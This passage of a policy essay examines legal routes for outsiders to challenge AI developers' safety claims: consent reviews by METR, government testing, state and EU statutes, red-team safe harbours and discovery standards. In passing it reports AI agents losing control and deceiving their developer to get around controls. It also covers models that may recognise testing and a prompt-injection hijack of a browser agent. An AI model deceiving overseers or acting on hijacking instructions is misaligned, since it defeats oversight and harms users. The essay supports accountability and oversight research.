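METR repeated the exercise for Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing a February version of the sabotage report and a March revision. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. METR expected the public version to match the March text in content, though perhaps not in exact wording, and promised an updated review if any changes affected its opinions.

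METR was more critical in May. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The criticism appears in METR's updated review, which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make after the first one. It does not show that the risk is high, but it does show that a reviewer who depends on a developer for access can still publicly reject the developer's reasoning.

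Anthropic's next risk report, in August, had no such review when it appeared. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors, can request one. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not done so and thinks it should at least do so next time. There is no sign that METR's criticism was the reason for the missing review. Still, the August report covers newer and more capable models than the ones METR had reviewed, and nobody outside the company could insist on an outside review.

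Consent can also allow comparisons between companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of what their AI agents might do inside the companies. METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the rest. The nonprofits suing five developers would need a court order to get comparable evidence. It might be hardest to get from SpaceX's AI business, the only defendant in that suit that did not take part in METR's study.

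### Government testing

The American government tests closed models too, under voluntary agreements. Its testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

In 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a web browser for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. Staff combined these with hidden instructions that hijacked the agent, and could take over the user's session in about half of their attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, and the public learned of them afterwards. This was useful work on a safeguard, but it did not require CAISI to examine how OpenAI had tested the product before release, so it could not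 have confirmed or refuted a claim about those tests.

Since then the public has seen less of CAISI's work. On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process to measure the hacking abilities of advanced models. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the order invites developers to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later, according to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order.

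Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible. Budd (2026) notes that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The public evaluations he cites are of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download those models, so outsiders could repeat the tests. They cannot do that for closed American models, where a published government result would be most useful.

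Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that the administration had also decided to show its testing framework only to participating companies. Protect Democracy sued for the records, and the first 132 pages it received were almost entirely redacted, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but it had no permanent leader and was still not publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former government officials as saying that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the center's findings. Others think closer ties to the White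 House might bring it more money. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

There is good reason to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help criminals. But when the whole program is secret, a developer can mention government testing in a system card and outsiders cannot find out how the model did.

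### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The European Union's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models sold there. Its voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but a company that does not sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements.

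| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| What the developer publishes | Its safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same | Summaries of its framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risks |
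| What it may leave out | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same | Sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Outside assessors | Optional, but the developer must disclose how far it used them | Optional | Usually required under the code, and the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| Who can enforce it | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission |
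| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 is most useful for testing a compliance claim. A large developer must follow its own published framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The same ban covers statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. A developer that redacts a published document must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Unlike Workday's opponents, a later plaintiff would therefore know that an unredacted copy should exist.

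California requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Most of OpenAI's more than 80 losses of control would probably not qualify on that ground. The break-in might qualify under another category, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public would not see the report in either case, because the statute exempts these reports from California's public records law. New York will allow only 72 hours to report an incident.

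Neither state gives an outside challenger a right to see the evidence or to sue over a false statement. She can complain to the attorney general, who decides whether to investigate. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, though it is unclear whether a private group could use a violation to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. Employees who work on safety have stronger rights. They can report serious dangers to the authorities and sue if the company retaliates, so the state may hear from witnesses who would otherwise stay silent.

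The EU gives its regulator more power. Signatories of the code must send a full model report to the Commission's AI Office, normally before release. They must also have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified after a proper search. The developer chooses those evaluators, who may worry about future work as METR does about future access. But the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself or through experts it appoints, and request access to the source code.

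Outsiders have only an indirect role in reviewing models in the EU. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint about its developer, but a university researcher who doubts a system card has no comparable right.

### Protection for uninvited testers

A challenger can attack a public product without an invitation, but most developers' terms of use forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a developer can close her account. It might also threaten to sue under anti-hacking or copyright law. The California statute that LASST is using against OpenAI could, in principle, be used against a researcher.

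In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and report flaws responsibly, and the technical safe harbour would be a promise not to suspend their accounts. Because a developer cannot easily tell a researcher's jailbreak attempts from a criminal's, the proposal would let an independent body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the idea.

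The law has changed little since then. The US Justice Department had adopted a policy in 2022 against prosecuting good-faith security research, but it is unclear how far this covers someone testing a chatbot for dangerous advice. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the ban did not cause the researchers' main obstacles, such as account suspensions.

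Companies have made some promises of their own. In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people for finding security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. Some developers also pay for jailbreaks. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single method that defeated all its biological safeguards. Participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement, so a winner might have been unable to tell the public how the safeguards failed.

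The EU code goes further by requiring signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with fewer safeguards. Signatories also promise not to take legal action against those evaluators or cut off their access because of their findings, as long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as user data and responsible disclosure. The developer still decides which evaluators' applications to accept.

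A safe harbour would help most with challenges to safeguard claims, which outsiders can already test. It would not give anyone access to the monitoring logs or the records of unpublished tests.

### Comparing the three routes

| | Consent | Statute | Litigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of reviewer | The developer agrees to a reviewer | The developer or the regulator | Each side hires its own expert, and a judge may appoint another |
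| Power to compel | None | The regulator's, backed by fines | The judge's, backed by sanctions |
| Internal records | Whatever the developer offers, which can include unredacted reasoning | Full reports for the EU regulator, mostly summaries for the public | Anything relevant and proportionate, often after long disputes |
| Questioning of staff | Informal, with people who are willing | Depends on the regulator's powers | Under oath, by the opposing lawyer |
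| Publication | Often subject to the developer's redactions | Redacted documents, with incident reports confidential in California | Open court and filings, but much of the evidence under seal |
| Speed | Four weeks for METR's inquiry | Incident reports within days or weeks, investigations with no fixed end | About 20 months for the New York Times to get usable logs |
| Cost | About $400,000 in computing for METR's inquiry, plus staff time | Compliance costs for developers and enforcement costs for taxpayers | Millions of dollars in the New York Times case, by OpenAI's account |

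The speeds differed partly because OpenAI was more willing to help METR than the newspapers. It raised the limits on how fast METR could run its models and collected new data within days, but fought the newspapers over each set of logs. The newspapers also wanted private conversations between users and ChatGPT, which raised privacy problems that transcripts of test agents mostly did not. A developer that did not want a review could be as slow with METR as with a plaintiff, or refuse.

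Developers may be most willing to agree to an outside review when the main facts are already public, as they were after the break-in, or when they expect a favourable result. Nobody publishes a list of the reviews that companies turned down, so the known examples probably make consent look more reliable than it is.

A reviewer's fear of losing access is also hard to measure from outside. METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that this fear does not stop a reviewer from rejecting a company's main argument. It may affect smaller decisions more, such as whether to fight over a redaction or push for an extra question. An opposing party in a lawsuit has no relationship with the company to protect, although her lawyers may exaggerate and her expert has a client to please.

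The routes can also interfere with one another. California could try to subpoena METR's private report on the break-in, with its 100 or more quotations, and the drafts that OpenAI edited. That might be faster than analysing the transcripts again. But if reviewers' files regularly became evidence, developers would have a reason to stop inviting reviewers, or to hire them through lawyers and claim legal privilege, as Workday did with its audits. A legal duty to allow outside review, like the one in the EU, would make it harder for developers to refuse reviews.

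## What a legal right to challenge a safety claim would need

The new laws in California, New York and the European Union let regulators examine a developer's safety claims but give outside challengers no right to do so. To create such a right, a legislature would have to decide who may use it, what they must show first, what they may see and what happens if they are right. Researchers have published proposals on most of these questions.

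### Who may challenge, and which claims

American courts mostly hear from people and companies that say they have lost something. *Visible to the Court* (Yu and Hutson, 2026) reviewed 559 federal court opinions involving AI, found in a search that ended in April 2026. Outside disputes about the use of AI in legal proceedings, individuals were plaintiffs in about 44% of the opinions, companies in about 40% and government bodies in about 6%. Nonprofits were counted in a leftover category that made up about 3%. None of the opinions concerned whether an AI system should be certified as safe. The review leaves out state courts, where California has since sued OpenAI.

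A legislature could instead let anyone bring a challenge, as freedom of information law lets anyone ask for records. Congress could allow this before a federal agency but not in federal court, where the Constitution requires every plaintiff to have an injury. But a researcher who lost before the agency might then have no injury that would let her appeal to a federal court, while a developer that lost could appeal because the ruling would injure it. Over time, judges would hear mostly from developers who thought the agency too strict. State courts set their own rules on standing and could hear both sides.

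The right also needs a definition of a safety claim. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) offer one in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They distinguish a description, such as a benchmark score, from a judgment that the model is safe enough. Their rules would apply when a paper argues for releasing a model, places it above or below a danger threshold, or concludes that its safeguards are adequate. Such a paper would have to include an inventory of its safety claims, with the scope of each and the evidence needed to check it.

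This definition would suit system cards if it also covered factual statements about tests and about the company's compliance with its own policies. Otherwise, a developer that published only figures would escape it, even though a false figure is easier to expose than a poor judgment.

An inventory would force developers to define the terms in their safety claims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. DeepMind could have answered any objection based on that definition by saying that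 it had meant something else.

### What a challenger must show first

A workable rule would require a challenger to name the claim, explain how it could be false and support that explanation with something an outsider can obtain. She might offer a test of the public product, a contradiction between two company documents, or a known failure in a similar system, the kind of evidence that helped Corey Pickett. Without any such requirement, developers would spend their time answering idle suspicions. But if the rule required internal evidence, she would need the kind of material she was seeking in order to get it, a problem that defeated many requests for source code.

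Barrett and colleagues did roughly this without any internal records. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm, so a model would need to be as good as the most skilled humans at acting unnoticed before it could cause such harm. The reviewers looked for cases where oversight had not stopped employees. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a software error.

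The second example is weaker than it looks because Knight's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion cutoff. Both examples were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike case casts enough doubt on the premise to justify asking DeepMind for the analysis behind it, and a threshold showing requires no more than that.

### Who decides

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposes a process close to a trial. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The paper recommends that regulators read it alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous. The paper takes the term "risk case" from Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a British military aircraft and concluded that reviewers of safety cases should concentrate on finding possible failures.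 Ideally, the two sides would exchange arguments several times and meet in person, as in the FDA's advisory committees, where outside experts deliberate, often in public, and then vote.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also suggests giving regulators a third party's risk case. Its authors warn that the most independent reviewers may have less time and less practical experience with frontier models than a developer's safety team.

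Another proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), would give professional auditors deep, secure access to non-public information so that they could verify developers' safety and security claims. These auditors could see far more than a challenger normally does, but would have no duty to argue against the developer. In the 1973 experiment with law students, when one investigator was partisan and the other neutral, the judge received evidence that leaned towards the partisan's side. A hearing could use an auditor to collect and preserve the records and a challenger to dispute the conclusions.

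If the panel belonged to a federal agency, it might be unable to fine anyone. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that people accused of fraud by the securities regulator have a right to a jury when it seeks civil penalties. Developers could raise the same objection to fines for false safety claims. The panel could probably still rule that a claim lacked support and order a correction, leaving any fine to a court.

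### How much the challenger may see

Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges deciding what an AI company must hand over. The first part compares what each side has, including data, computing power and expertise. The request fails if the requesting party could already prove her case or could not prove it even with everything the producing party has.

The second condition causes a problem when a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. A challenger might be unable to prove a claim about its behaviour false even with all of the developer's records. Her request would fail, and the claim would stand even though the developer could not prove it either. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would solve this. The challenger would then need to show only that the records do not support the claim, which she could do by reading them.

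The second part of the test compares the request with a baseline, which is the least access she would need to reproduce the elements of her legal claim. The request passes if

benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access ÷ risk of baseline access

The benefit is roughly what the challenger would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is what the developer could lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is. In the third part, the developer may propose a substitute or extra safeguards if they serve the challenger's purpose equally well and do not lower the ratio of benefit to risk. A developer that cares most about secrecy may offer to accept an adverse inference instead of handing over the records.

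A test that requires a request to match the baseline's ratio of benefit to risk favours small, safe requests over valuable ones. Suppose the baseline is query access to the model, with a benefit of 4 and a risk of 1, for a ratio of 4. If the challenger asks for the developer's test logs, with a benefit of 9 and a risk of 3, the request fails because its ratio is only 3. Yet the logs' benefit exceeds their risk by 6, compared with 3 for query access. Asking for both also fails, because the combined ratio is 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25, if the benefits and risks simply add up.

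A judge can use a ratio without measuring benefit and risk in the same unit, which subtraction would require. But the result depends heavily on estimates. If the judge put the risk of the logs at 2.25 instead of 3, the request would pass. Replacement cost is also a poor measure of the logs' value, because no amount of money would let an outsider recreate a record of what happened inside a company last June.

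A challenger can improve her chances by including safeguards in her request, because the developer proposes them only in the third part of the test, which a request reaches only if it passes the earlier parts. If she offers to have one outside expert read the logs on the developer's premises, and this lowers the risk to 2, the ratio becomes 4.5 and she passes.

The challenger's choice of legal claim matters even more. If she claims a safeguard fails too often, the baseline, meaning the least access she needs, may be query access. If she claims the developer misreported its test, the baseline is the test log. The baseline ratio is then 3, and her request for the log meets it exactly. A statute could therefore open many more records if it let challengers contest how a developer reported a test as well as what it concluded.

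### Who pays, how long it takes and what follows

Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators fund expert testers so that at least as much effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The work of Barrett's team gives some idea of the minimum cost. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months, to produce a single round of criticism. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, that would cost $80,000, which equals the fees for 16 hours of work by Musk's expert witness in his case against OpenAI. The team was only reviewing a published argument, and searching logs and rerunning tests would cost far more.

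Developers could fund challenges to their safety claims, but they should not choose who receives the money. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises plans for private bodies to certify AI companies, including a Connecticut pilot that may approve up to five such bodies. Under these plans, the developer would typically select and pay its certifier, which gives the certifier a reason to be lenient. A levy on large developers would avoid this if the tribunal controlled the money and awarded it to challengers who had met the threshold.

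Sampling can limit the cost of producing evidence. Cen and colleagues cite *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, an employment case in which old emails were stored on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The judge used a sample to estimate the value of a full search, and eventually made the employee who wanted the emails pay part of the cost. A safety tribunal could likewise order a few days of logs before deciding whether to order a year's worth.

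Six reviewers working full time could do four person-months of work in about three weeks. A tribunal might allow one week to rule on the threshold showing, two for the developer to produce records, three for the review, and two for a hearing and decision. The total of eight weeks would take up most of the time between recent versions of Anthropic's Fable. The tribunal would also miss these deadlines if a developer could delay as OpenAI did with its chat logs, so it would need the power to decide without the missing records and count their absence against the developer.

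Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest a remedy that does not require disclosure. Under their proposal for conference papers, a claim gets full weight if anyone can check the evidence, and somewhat less if only a confidential panel can. If no outsider can check the evidence, the claim may appear as context but not as support for the conclusion that a model is below a threshold or ready for release. If the same rule applied to system cards, a developer could keep its records secret but would have to replace "our safeguards are adequate" with a narrower claim such as "we found no failures in 300 prompts that we chose".

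Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that regulators immediately revoke a system's certification when new evidence invalidates its safety case. This only works if the developer has a certification to revoke, and the American laws covered here do not require one before release. Without that requirement, the strongest remedies would be a court order to change a practice and a fine for a knowingly false claim. Correcting only the wording of a claim would not change the model.

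### An invented example

Suppose that a developer tests a safeguard with 300 harmful requests, sees no failures and calls the safeguard "robust" in its system card. If the true failure rate were 1%, the test would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the result supports an upper bound of about 1% at 95% confidence. A challenger then sends 2,000 harmful requests to the public product, and the safeguard fails on 31 of them. That is a failure rate of 1.55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 2.2%.

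The difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If the safeguard's true failure rate were 1.55%, a single run of 300 requests would have less than a 1% chance of showing no failures. Discovery could reveal whether the developer ran the test only once. If the developer had repeated the test 75 times and published the best result, it would have had about an even chance of getting at least one run with no failures.

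The records would also show how staff chose the 300 prompts. Perhaps they started with 320 and dropped 20 as ambiguous after seeing the answers. If five of those 20 had got through, the failure rate before the cut would have been 5 in 320, or about 1.6%, almost exactly the rate the challenger found.

The results could also differ without anyone having done anything wrong, if the developer's 300 prompts were all short messages. Suppose 500 of the challenger's 2,000 attempts were long conversations, and these produced 28 of her 31 failures. The safeguard then failed in 5.6% of the long conversations and 0.2% of the other attempts. At a failure rate of 0.2%, 300 short prompts would produce no failures about 55% of the time. Both sides would have reported their results correctly, but the word "robust" would be wrong. The challenger can sort her own results by length, but she needs the developer's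 prompts to know whether length explains the difference.

On-site testing would also help if the developer objects that she tested a later version of the model or counted harmless answers as failures. A neutral expert could run both sets of prompts on the version described in the system card and have the answers graded by people who don't know which side wrote the prompts. If the graders confirmed only 12 of her 31 failures, her failure rate would fall to 0.6%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 1.0%, and would no longer contradict the developer's result.

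Cross-examination would come after both of these. If an email showed that an engineer had suggested testing long conversations, the challenger's lawyer could ask the manager who refused why she did so. She may have run out of time or expected the model to fail. The card would need the same correction either way, but refusing because she expected failures could justify a penalty.

The developer's lawyer would also question the challenger. The challenger might admit that all 31 failures came from one trick, which she found after weeks of searching and then repeated with small changes. Her attempts would then not be independent, so the interval should be wider than 1.1% to 2.2%, and the failure rate she measured would be weak evidence of how often ordinary attacks succeed.

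### Retired models and scarce experts

By the time of a ruling, the developer may have replaced the model, but it could keep a copy. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Rerunning a test also requires the filters, settings and software that surrounded the model. Cen and colleagues expect developers to argue that running retired models is too expensive. Requiring developers to preserve the whole system only until the deadline for challenges has passed would limit that expense.

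A ruling about an old model stays useful if the developer tests the next one in the same way. Barrett and colleagues say that a safety case should state what would make it invalid. They point out that DeepMind's argument relied on its model lacking certain abilities, many of which developers are actively trying to give their models. If a system card stated such a condition, challengers would know when to re-examine the safety claim.

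The shortage of independent experts may be less severe than it seems. Barrett's team combined knowledge of safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and some members had never worked on a safety case before. They spent part of their time reconstructing material that DeepMind had not published, such as an analysis of how the model might cause harm, and could have done a more thorough assessment with access to the originals. But they mostly assessed an argument, and checking the code that runs an evaluation takes skills that are harder to find outside the developers.

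### Rivals and cautious employees

A competitor could use the right to tie up a developer during a product launch or to learn how it tests its models. In the federal cases that Yu and Hutson classified, companies that sued over AI most often sued over intellectual property. For example, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it took trade secrets through former xAI employees. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she then refused xAI a six-month pause to investigate, reasoning that it should have investigated before suing. OpenAI had called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

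xAI amended its complaint, and the judge dismissed it again without another chance to revise it. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. A failed case is not necessarily an abusive one, but this one suggests that a threshold requirement can stop a rival early. The same requirement stops public-interest groups, which usually have less to spend on investigating first.

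Banning competitors from bringing challenges would exclude the challengers with the most expertise and computing power. Musk competes with OpenAI, and his suit against it produced sworn testimony about skipped safety reviews. A better rule might let competitors submit evidence but allow only a neutral expert to see the developer's records. It could also make a competitor pay the developer's costs for a baseless challenge, and require all challengers to name their funders so that a company could not secretly act through a nonprofit.

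Employees may also write less down if they expect an opponent to read it. Idaho's health department followed legal advice to stop testing its benefits formula, so this worry is realistic, though nobody knows how large the effect would be at AI developers. Publishing criticism can have a similar effect. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their review might discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

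American law bars people who sue for damages over an air accident from using the National Transportation Safety Board's report on it as evidence, but lets them use its investigators' factual reports. An AI statute could similarly protect the analysis that staff write after an incident while letting challengers use logs, test results and records of release decisions. Challengers would lose some evidence of what managers understood, so the protection should not cover warnings written before a release, which may be the only proof that a company knew its claim was doubtful.

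### What counts as safe

Even with every record, a tribunal would need a standard for judging them. Barrett and colleagues thought DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked expert-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use. Two honest experts could agree about the test scores but disagree about what they imply for real use.

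The tribunal could hold each developer to its own published standard, but this would reward companies that set vague or undemanding ones. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to publish guidelines and turn them into fixed requirements where possible. In their example from aviation, a navigation system must locate an aircraft to within ten nautical miles with a specified reliability. AI has few numerical requirements like this. Until it has more, a tribunal would be better at deciding whether a developer ran and reported a test accurately than whether a model is safe.

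### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A developer could also argue that the right itself is unconstitutional. xAI is making that kind of argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The company sued Attorney General Rob Bonta in December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by taking the company's trade secrets without compensation, and the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

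In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's case against it continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that xAI had not identified any particular secret. The company argued that differences between companies' datasets were valuable but did not allege that its own datasets were unusual. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about "generalizations and hypotheticals".

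The free speech argument came closer to succeeding. Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. For commercial speech, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and requires no more than necessary. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on this point, but to get an injunction it had to show that it was likely to win. He left open whether the law requires more than necessary, which fuller evidence could settle.

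xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. LASST, the group suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, filed a brief for California's side with 28 scholars and organisations. They compare the summaries to ingredient labels, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes another brief, which argues that transparency laws can break developers' monopoly on information about their models. On November 18 xAI asked the court to reverse Bernal's decision. The court had not published a ruling by November 28, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

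Two other Ninth Circuit decisions suggest where the limits are. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the court considered a law that made social media companies report how they handled subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta* summarises the holding that these reports were not commercial speech, so the law faced the strictest form of review. In November 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the court allowed California to require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risks.

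If judges treat AI the same way, a duty to report how many times a developer lost control of its agents would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a duty to publish an opinion about catastrophic risk. A right to challenge a developer's voluntary claims would be even more likely to survive, because the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial statements. However, a developer might argue that its system card contributes to scientific debate and is not an advertisement.

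Limiting the right to safety claims made after the law takes effect would help answer the trade secrets argument. Sokhansanj explains that a company's case for compensation depends partly on whether it could reasonably expect secrecy when it developed the information. AB 2013 covers models released since 2022, which helps xAI's case. A developer that published a system card after a challenge law took effect would have had warning. Its records would also go only to a tribunal and a few experts under a protective order, while AB 2013 requires public disclosure.

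The legally safest design has a practical weakness, however. If the right covers only voluntary claims, a developer can avoid challenges by claiming less. Requiring every developer to state whether its model is safe enough to release would close that gap, but it would also invite the objection that succeeded in *X Corp.*
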